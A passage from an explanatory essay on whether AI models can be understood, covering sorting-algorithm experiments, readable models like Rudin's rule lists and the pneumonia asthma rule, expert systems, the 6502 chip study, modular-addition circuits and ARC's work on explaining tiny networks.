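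All three versions ended with fewer errors than the standard routines when some numbers were frozen. When other numbers could still move the frozen ones, bubble sort left an average of 0 errors with one frozen number, 0.8 with two and 2.64 with three. A single frozen number caused no errors because either number in a neighbouring pair can start a swap, so its neighbours can move it into place. Two frozen numbers side by side in the wrong order would stay that way, because neither could start the swap. When nothing could move the frozen numbers, the averages rose to 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37.

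Zhang and colleagues also found what they called delayed gratification, in which an array moved away from its goal before getting closer to it. They measured progress by the share of numbers that are larger than the one before. This share sometimes fell and then rose further, and they compared this pattern to going around a barrier. When the number of frozen numbers increased from zero to three, their index of this behaviour rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for bubble sort and from 1.1 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend. They took the increases as evidence that the backtracking was a response to obstacles and not random.

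This backtracking depends on how progress is measured. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two numbers are larger than the one before, the 4 and the 3. If bubble sort swaps the 4 and the 1, the list becomes 2, 1, 4, 3, and only the 4 is larger than the one before. Progress falls by this measure even though no number is frozen and there is no barrier to go around. Two more swaps put the list in order. Another measure counts all the pairs that are in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. Over the three swaps, this count falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers it by exactly one, with or without frozen numbers, so by this measure bubble sort never moves away from its goal.

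The result that Zhang and colleagues found most unexpected came from arrays in which some numbers followed one set of rules and the rest another, assigned at random. No number had any way to detect which rules another followed. About half the neighbouring pairs shared the same rules at the start and at the end, but the share was higher in between. For comparison, they also ran arrays in which the two labels stood for identical rules. The highest shares, averaged over 100 runs, were:

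| Rules in the array | Different rules | Identical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The comparison runs are above 0.5, probably because the highest value of anything that fluctuates is above its average. The effect of different rules is therefore between 0.04 and 0.12, much smaller than the distance from 0.5.

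Zhang and colleagues proposed that numbers with faster rules reach their part of the list first and stay together until the slower ones catch up. In their runs, selection sort took about 1,100 swaps, while bubble and insertion sort took nearly 2,500 each. Consistent with this proposal, clustering was weakest when bubble and insertion sort were mixed. When the researchers allowed repeated values, so that sorting no longer had to break up the clusters, the clusters lasted to the end only in the mixtures that included selection sort.

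They accept that everything in the arrays follows from the rules ("there is no magic here"), but maintain that such behaviour is extremely hard to predict beforehand. They also suggest that the arrays can aim for a particular level of clustering, such as 0.69, which the results don't support. They define a goal as a state that a system can reach despite a range of challenges. To show that a particular level of clustering is a goal, they would need to scatter the clusters partway through and see whether the clusters formed again at the same level.

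The podcaster Brett Hall (2026), in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, questions how surprising the results are and discusses Levin's claim that these well-known algorithms behave in ways nobody had noticed because nobody had looked. After hearing Hall, a pseudonymous forum user, vladiim, objected in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* that giving each number its own rules creates a new system. Researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns, as in John Conway's Game of Life from 1970. The objection is right about clustering, which requires numbers with different rules and so can't happen in a routine with one controller. It is weaker against delayed gratification, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the standard routines. vladiim also thought it obvious that numbers with different rules would separate, but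 those following bubble sort and insertion sort hardly did.

### Failures of prediction and failures of explanation

Someone who knew the rules of the sorting arrays but failed to foresee the clusters lacked an explanation. Once the researchers had compared the speeds of the rules, they could say which mixtures should form lasting clusters. Anyone who thought of making this comparison could have done so from the start and predicted the clusters easily.

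Someone who can't state the millionth value in the middle column of Rule 30 may lack only the time to calculate it. The rule explains why each cell takes the value it does, and if Wolfram's conjecture is true, no further insight would make the calculation much shorter. Some features of the column as a whole might still need explaining, such as why 0s and 1s seem to be about equally common.

It is often unclear whether a trained network is hard to predict because it follows no simpler procedure or because nobody has found one. NP-completeness shows that a few hundred units can encode a puzzle that no known method solves quickly, but training may not have produced anything like that. A collision-avoidance network might estimate how long two aircraft have before they meet and compare this with a limit. An engineer who knew this could predict most of the network's advice without checking any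 combinations of units, and would know to look for mistakes near the limit. Until someone has looked for such a procedure, the difficulty of predicting the network is not evidence that it has none.

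## Whether hand-written programs are easier to understand than learned networks

An engineer who doesn't want to search a trained network for its procedure can choose a system whose procedure is readable from the start. This doesn't have to be a hand-written program, though many people assume it does. Readability is a separate matter from who wrote the rules, and some of the most readable models come from machine learning.

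### Rules that a person can check

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read. One of her examples predicts whether someone leaving jail will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
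- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for anyone its rules don't cover. A judge can check a prediction in seconds. For example, no rule fits a 22-year-old woman with one earlier offence, so the list predicts no arrest for her. The judge can also see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that separately.

Many American courts use COMPAS instead, a commercial system that needs more than 130 items of information about each person. Rudin reports that the two are similarly accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of items, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. The company keeps its formula secret, so a prisoner would struggle to show that an error had changed his score.

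People usually explain an unreadable model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that if the second model matched the first in every case, nobody would need the first. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it misrepresents the first model in the other 10 per cent. It may also reach the same predictions using different factors. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal record.

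Rudin calls it a myth that complicated models are more accurate when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. She accepts that deep networks have a large advantage with images.

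Her comparison gives no support to hand-written programs as such. A learning algorithm called CORELS found the three rules, whereas experts designed COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of three rules that gets 34 per cent of cases wrong has a value of 0.37, and a list of ten rules that gets 30 per cent wrong has a value of 0.40, so CORELS prefers the shorter list. Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be readable too if the company published it.

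### The asthma rule

A medical project from the mid-1990s gives better evidence that reading a model can matter. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with one network reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

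Another method learned readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the team asked doctors about this rule, they considered asthma a serious danger but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent these patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

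The networks had almost certainly also learned from the records that asthma lowers risk. The team knew several ways to correct this, but nobody knew what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but a person could change that one weight by hand.

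Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model. Its risk score is a sum of separate terms, one for each fact about the patient and ten more for pairs of facts. The term for age rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. Leaving the paired terms aside, that difference multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.8, whatever else is wrong with the patient. The term for asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers could see and remove it. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these records they got a readable model without giving up accuracy.

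Reading the rule wasn't enough to discover the problem, though. The rule doesn't mention intensive care, and a reader who didn't know that asthma is dangerous would have had no reason to question it. The names in the data could also mislead. A heart rate of 0, recorded for 91 per cent of the patients, meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal.

### The argument from labels

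John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that names like these make models look much more readable than they are. His example is a small causal model of a slippery pavement, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another:

```
season → rain         season → sprinkler
rain → wet            sprinkler → wet
wet → slippery
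```

Suppose that on a spring day the chance of rain is 0.6, the chance that the sprinkler runs is 0.1 whether or not it rains, and either one wets the pavement. The chance of a wet pavement is then 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64. Wentworth replaces the labels with random strings, such as these:

```
k7 → q2               k7 → z9
q2 → m4               z9 → m4
m4 → t1
```

The calculation still gives 0.64, because the program never used the meaning of "rain". Wentworth notes that the same arrows could show how the season affects his room's temperature and how much he exercises, how these affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects his work the next day. In his view, interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world. Doing this for m4 is the same kind of task as doing it for a unit in a neural network. Labeling a part "tree" doesn't show that it reliably tracks trees.

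Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He thought a programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. He also blamed the name of the General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell and Simon, for a lot of needless excitement. McDermott worried that names make a program seem more intelligent than it is, while Wentworth worries that they make it seem better understood than it is.

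People can check a program's labels, often easily if the program is small, though Wentworth is right that a label proves nothing. If someone renamed the part of a chess program that measures king safety, the code would still count the pawns around the king, and a reader who knew how the program stored the board could work out what the part was for. If k7 came from a calendar and m4 from a moisture sensor, anyone who traced the wires could restore both names. A programmer's label is also evidence of what he meant the part to do, even if he failed, whereas nobody meant an individual weight in a trained network to do anything in particular.

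### How many parts there are

A commenter who liked Wentworth's argument still thought his title was too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts matters. A model with 5 is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, though people can't interpret a model with either a trillion or a quadrillion. The commenter expected that models made of logic or probabilities would also need billions of unlabelled parts to match human intelligence.

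The difficulty grows quickly with the number of names. In the pavement model, a reader who knew the five names, but not which string each belonged to, would have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possibilities to consider. Some weather records would soon narrow these down. With 20 names there would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities.

Zachary Lipton had already questioned the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people might mean when they call a model transparent:

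- *Simulatability*: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, number and step has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training method well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

Simulatability depends mainly on size. A linear model with 10,000 inputs requires 10,000 multiplications, whereas anyone can work through the three-unit network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and one that is 20 questions deep can have about a million endings. A person can follow one case through such a tree in a minute but could never take in all of it. Lipton concludes that long rule lists, deep trees and linear models with very many inputs can be less transparent than fairly compact networks. However,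 few networks in practical use are compact. AlexNet, an image classifier cited as an example in Nautilus, has more than 60 million weights.

Even a small model with clear labels can be easy to misread. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on which other facts the model includes. In this invented example, older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu:

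| People who caught flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 16 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Younger | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Everyone | 17 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

A model that ignores age would link vaccination to a slightly higher risk, while one that includes age would show that vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. The label "vaccination" is accurate in both models, but a reader who took its weight in the first model as the vaccine's effect would wrongly conclude that the vaccine slightly raises the risk.

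Linear models are usually more algorithmically transparent than deep networks because their training provably reaches a unique solution. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

### MYCIN and XCON

Expert systems, which were popular in the 1970s and 1980s, are a good test of whether labelled rules make a large program understandable. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. When the program asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see which rule would use the answer.

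William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces one such exchange. When MYCIN prompts the user to say whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, the user types WHY three times. The replies show that the answer helps determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed, which helps determine whether he has received corticosteroids, which helps identify the bacteria causing his meningitis. If the meningitis is bacterial, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the last rule assigns a certainty of 0.4 to *E. coli* and 0.2 to *Klebsiella pneumoniae*.

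Clancey wanted to use these rules to teach medical students and found that the replies explained surprisingly little. The rule lists these particular bacteria because they normally live in the body and steroids weaken the body's control of them, but MYCIN contained no record of that reason. Another rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew all the words in this rule but didn't see why it was correct. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who knows this might still prescribe it if no other drug could save the child's life, but someone who knows only the rule has no basis for making that exception.

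These missing reasons concern medicine, not how the program works. MYCIN's WHY command did show how the program used an answer, and the builders of a large network usually can't offer a comparable explanation. The asthma rule was similar, since everyone could see what the model had learned but had to look outside the model to find out why the pattern held.

Clancey also found gaps in what could be explained about the program itself. MYCIN tried the rules for a given question in the order in which people had entered them, so it often considered one disease before another only because somebody had typed one rule first. The order of conditions inside a rule, by contrast, could reflect a doctor's strategy. The steroids rule checks for meningitis before it checks whether the infection is bacterial, but its author left no record of the reason.

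*Is deep learning a new kind of programming* suggests that when part of an ordinary program is puzzling, it should be possible to find someone who understands that part, or once did. Networks lack this advantage because nobody chose their weights. But the advantage is limited when a program's rules come from experts. Clancey reports that physicians often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they had clearly not been using those reasons. Experts may find part of their skill as hard to put into words as a trained network's makers find its procedure.

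The Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts of each computer should fit together. Engineers found XCON harder to modify as it grew. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that it had reached 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The company rebuilt it in a new language designed to organize the rules better. An engineer could read any single rule, but the effect of changing it depended on which of the thousands of others might apply at the same time.

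### What people do with a readable model

People often prefer a model they can read. Nautilus reports that an insurance company chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network because its staff could relate to the rules more easily. It is less clear that seeing how a model works helps people make better decisions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Most participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the numbers in the formula, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, the two-fact and eight-fact versions gave the same rounded prices, so any difference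 in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the formula.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact formula without seeing inside it, although everyone would have done better on average by simply accepting the predictions. People who saw all eight numbers were worse at guessing the formula's output than people who saw no numbers. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result. This fits Lipton's point that a model can be completely open and still too big to follow.

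The experiment also included a strange apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which makes its price far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the mistake. The second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to a tenth, had the same result.

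In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the groups no longer clearly differed. In the fourth, with 800 people, the difference returned for those who received no warning but largely disappeared for those who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

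The participants were members of the public paid a dollar or two for a short task, and all the experiments used the same kind of formula. Doctors or engineers working with a familiar model might do better. The researchers themselves easily found the formula's weakness by looking at how much it added for a bathroom, then invented apartments that would make it fail. They say this would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. The pneumonia team also found the asthma rule while studying a whole model with doctors' help, before anyone used the model to make decisions about patients. A readable model seems to help most when someone has time to examine it and knows the subject well enough to recognize a mistake.

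## Attempts to explain small systems completely

A mistaken explanation of a large network can go uncorrected for a long time because nobody has the correct one to compare it with. Explanations of small systems are easier to check. Researchers may already know the design, or be able to try every input, or be able to predict a quantity from the weights and then measure it.

### A chip that runs three games

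*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, a processor that textbooks already explain correctly. The Apple I computer used this chip, and Atari's game console used an almost identical one. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, are connected. Their simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and the games as its behaviours, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

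One method is to destroy part of an animal's brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose loss stopped some games but not others. A few of these seemed to be "Donkey Kong transistors", needed only for that game.

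The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for example) and fetches the next. Its transistors form adders and other simple circuits that any program can use, so no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. If only one of the three games happens to need a certain circuit while starting up, damage to that circuit will stop only that game, but a fourth game might need it too.

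The other methods had similar results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical search for influences between regions of the chip correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another analysis picked out the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real, but nobody could have worked out the cycle of instructions from them.

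The chip clearly has a good explanation, since students learn it, so the failure lies with the methods or with how the researchers used them. They observed the chip only while it started up three games. They thought disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. They also thought that once somebody had the right idea about the chip's structure, testing it would be fairly easy. A person who knew binary arithmetic could look for an adder, but the data gave no reason to look for one.

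### Addition on a circle

Researchers have looked for tasks so simple that they can work out the whole procedure a network has learned. The most studied is modular addition, in which counting starts again from 0 when a total reaches a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 10 + 5 = 3.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to add pairs of numbers modulo the prime 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. The network soon got every training pair right while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this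 delayed improvement grokking.

From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out a procedure that uses sines and cosines. On the 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, it would add 10 and 5 like this:

1. Place each number on a circle. The 10 goes at 300 degrees and the 5 at 150. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5).
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle from two school formulas, cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. These give 0 and 1, the point at 90 degrees.
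3. Score every possible answer, c, by cos(a + b − c), which equals cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.
4. Choose the answer with the highest score.

With 113 numbers in order around one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The trained network used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn apart. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2. A wrong answer may score well on one or two circles, but it scores below 1 on all five.

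Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they removed any of the five frequencies from the output, the error rose sharply. When they removed everything else, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the parts their explanation left out had been slightly worsening the network's performance. They also replaced 433 of its 512 units with formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the error by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

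The procedure gives correct answers for thousands of pairs that the network never saw, which is good evidence against the view that networks contain only data and correlations. The explanation also showed that the method developed gradually, although the test scores suggest that the network memorized for thousands of passes and then suddenly found it. The circles formed inside the network between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the scores on new pairs stayed low. The scores rose afterwards, when a training rule that penalizes large weights removed the memorized answers.

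### A second procedure, or the same one

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in a network's design could apparently lead to a different procedure. They called the procedure described above the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

On the 12-hour clock, the halfway point between 1 and 2 lies in the direction of 45 degrees. The halfway point between 10 and 5 lies in the opposite direction, at 225 degrees. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and the halfway point of every other pair that adds up to 3 is on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the halfway point. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because their halfway point is always the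 centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite each other on a circle, but many were nearly opposite. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when limited to one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. Accuracy improved because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in this network's outputs, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Other networks used more complicated procedures or several at once.

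Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the same two trained networks and disputed that one of them was a Clock. They studied all the units that share a frequency as a group. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, each group's activity formed a filled disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

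*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes the circles as a regular finding across studies of modular addition. The dispute is about the step that combines the two numbers, and partly about what counts as one procedure. By Zhong and colleagues' measure, the Pizza network's confidence in the correct answer depends heavily on how far apart the two numbers are, while the other network's depends on it much less. Readers may count two procedures if they care about that difference, but will count one if they care about the disc.

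*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a still more general description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. Similarly, each circle narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave one. A programmer can write modular addition in one line, but after three years of research on how networks do it, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026) still treated their method as partly unexplained. It proposes an account of how networks with two layers use the circles to carry out the addition precisely.

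### Thousands of explanations for one network

The dispute over the Clock assumes that one explanation is correct and the others are wrong. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. One network detects whether exactly one of two switches is on, using two layers of three units each between input and output.

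One way to explain a network is to find a part of it that does the task alone, then work out what each unit in that part computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such parts that gave perfect answers. They could interpret each part as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The other way is to start with a formula and look for units that correspond to its intermediate steps. Both formulas they tried fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways. Each of these 159 passed a test in which the researchers changed a unit's value and checked that the output changed as the formula required.

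The outputs of a single unit can fit more than one description of what it computes. Suppose a unit takes two switches as inputs and outputs the number that are on. If a researcher counts 1 and 2 as "yes", the unit detects whether at least one switch is on. If she counts only 2 as "yes", it detects whether both are on.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations of the first type rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer units were spare, but the effect levelled off at about four tasks. The researchers also looked for the sparsest explanation, but that did not narrow the choice to one.

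These totals are partly due to Méloux and colleagues requiring explanations to treat every unit as a two-valued logic gate, which the unit in the example isn't. "It counts the switches that are on" describes that unit better than either reading and explains why both seemed to work. Many of the 85 parts may also differ only in whether they include a unit that does little. Still, the result is a strong reason to keep looking after finding one explanation that passes the usual tests.

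Méloux and colleagues also consider whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour can use any explanation that lets her do so. But showing that a procedure fits a network doesn't establish that the network follows it, which matters, for instance, to someone who thinks only some procedures are intelligent.

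### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unconnected with Chollet's puzzles, has proposed a stricter standard. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks ARC has studied longest take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that finds its position perfectly with two hidden units. After reading the first number, x, the units hold max(0, x) and max(0, −x). After reading the second number, y, they hold max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y). The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, and the score for the second position is the second unit minus the first.

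| List | Units after the first number | Units after the second number | Scores for the two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and −2 |
| 5, 3 | 5 and 0 | 0 and 2 | −2 and 2 |

In both lists, the position of the 3 gets the higher score.

The trained version's ten weights have the same pattern of signs, but their sizes are slightly off. The difference between its two scores always has the form ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions contains the pair (x, y). In four regions, the network is always correct. The other two contain the line x = y, where the correct answer changes, so the network would be perfect only if a and b were equal there, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

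From this, ARC could calculate how often the network makes mistakes. The network changes its answer along a line, which the small difference between a and b tilts by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The line runs in two directions from the centre, so the network is wrong in two thin wedges with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. The test numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0, which spreads the pairs evenly in every direction. A full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

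For ARC, an explanation of a network is an estimate of this kind, deduced from the weights rather than from trying examples. ARC judges these estimates in two ways. One is to compare their accuracy with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat when mistakes are common. If a network is right about 95 per cent of the time, a thousand random lists are enough to estimate its accuracy with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. Sampling does much worse when mistakes are rare, and would have needed tens of thousands of lists to match the calculation for the ten-weight network. A single estimate might be right by luck, so ARC averages the error over many slightly altered copies of a network.

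The other test, surprise accounting, asks how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. For the ten-weight network, ARC counted:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for checking which of a and b was larger in the four safe regions
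- 22 bits for finding that a and b were nearly equal in the other two regions, since a match to 1 part in 2,048, or 2¹¹, is as surprising as 11 coin tosses.

The total is 40 bits, and almost nothing about the network's accuracy remains surprising. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, though it did not measure the selection directly.

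Under surprise accounting, checking every case is usually a poor explanation because each check adds bits to the total. Six regions are few enough to check, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For a longer list, the checks could soon take more bits than the weights.

ARC's next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries between its parts to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate roughly matched the result from sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than with the first. They also built a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

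Researchers have not managed to fully explain a network with 16 hidden units and 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They do understand some of its parts, including two units that keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, one unit takes the sum of the pair's previous values, and the other takes the new number minus that sum, or 0 if the result is negative. On the list 3, 9, 7, the pair's values are 0 and 3, then 3 and 6, then 9 and 0. Their sum is always the largest number so far, once a positive number has appeared.

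Three more units help find the largest number when one item is left out. This is useful because leaving out the 9 from 3, 9, 7 lowers the maximum to 7, the second-largest number, while leaving out the 3 or the 7 doesn't change the maximum. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99 per cent of the time.

That hand-built network shows that ARC knows a good method for the task, but not that the trained network uses it. It has 22 hidden units, while the trained network has 16, most of which have no known counterpart in it. It also makes far fewer mistakes, so it can't explain why the trained network gets nearly one list in twenty wrong. Most of the other 11 trained units have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation matter more as the units become more complex. Volunteers answering ARC's challenge to explain the trained network have since described more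 of it, including units that seem to record how long ago the largest number appeared.

### Estimates that nobody can read

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how many samples an explanation can save. A network outputs "yes" only if three independent conditions hold. If each holds about once in a million inputs, all three hold about once in 10¹⁸, and a researcher would need roughly that many samples to see it happen. If she knows the structure, she can estimate each condition's probability separately with a million samples, three million in all, and multiply the three estimates.

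ARC now wants a program that finds and uses such structure automatically. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes one that works on networks with random, untrained weights. The program estimates how values are distributed in each layer without running the network on any input, and it beats sampling when the layers are wide. ARC reports that the method breaks down as the number of layers grows, and has announced a contest to improve it. Entrants receive a network's weights and must predict the average output of each unit. The contest uses random networks because trained ones are remarkably hard, according to its host, AIcrowd.

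Even if the program eventually works on trained networks, it may not satisfy people who want to understand them. ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. An automatic method could correctly estimate a network's accuracy at 95.3 per cent through millions of steps that no person could follow. This would explain the accuracy better than test results would, because the method would derive the figure from the weights. But it might not help anyone identify what kind of input list the network gets wrong.

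### Networks with a known answer

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems whose workings people already know. Lindner and colleagues (2023) made this possible for transformers with *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it.

One simple program calculates, at each point in a text, what share of the letters so far are x. For the text "a x x b", the answers are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, giving 0, 1, 1, 0, and then averages the marks up to each point. In the transformer compiled from this program, one part marks the letters, and an attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in a text, averages the marks. A researcher can give the transformer's weights to someone who hasn't seen the program, or to an automatic method, and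 check whether they find these two parts.

The check has to count the connections a method reports wrongly as well as those it misses. If the program uses 10 connections and a method reports 12, 9 of them correctly, the method has found 90 per cent of the true connections, but a quarter of the connections it reported are wrong.

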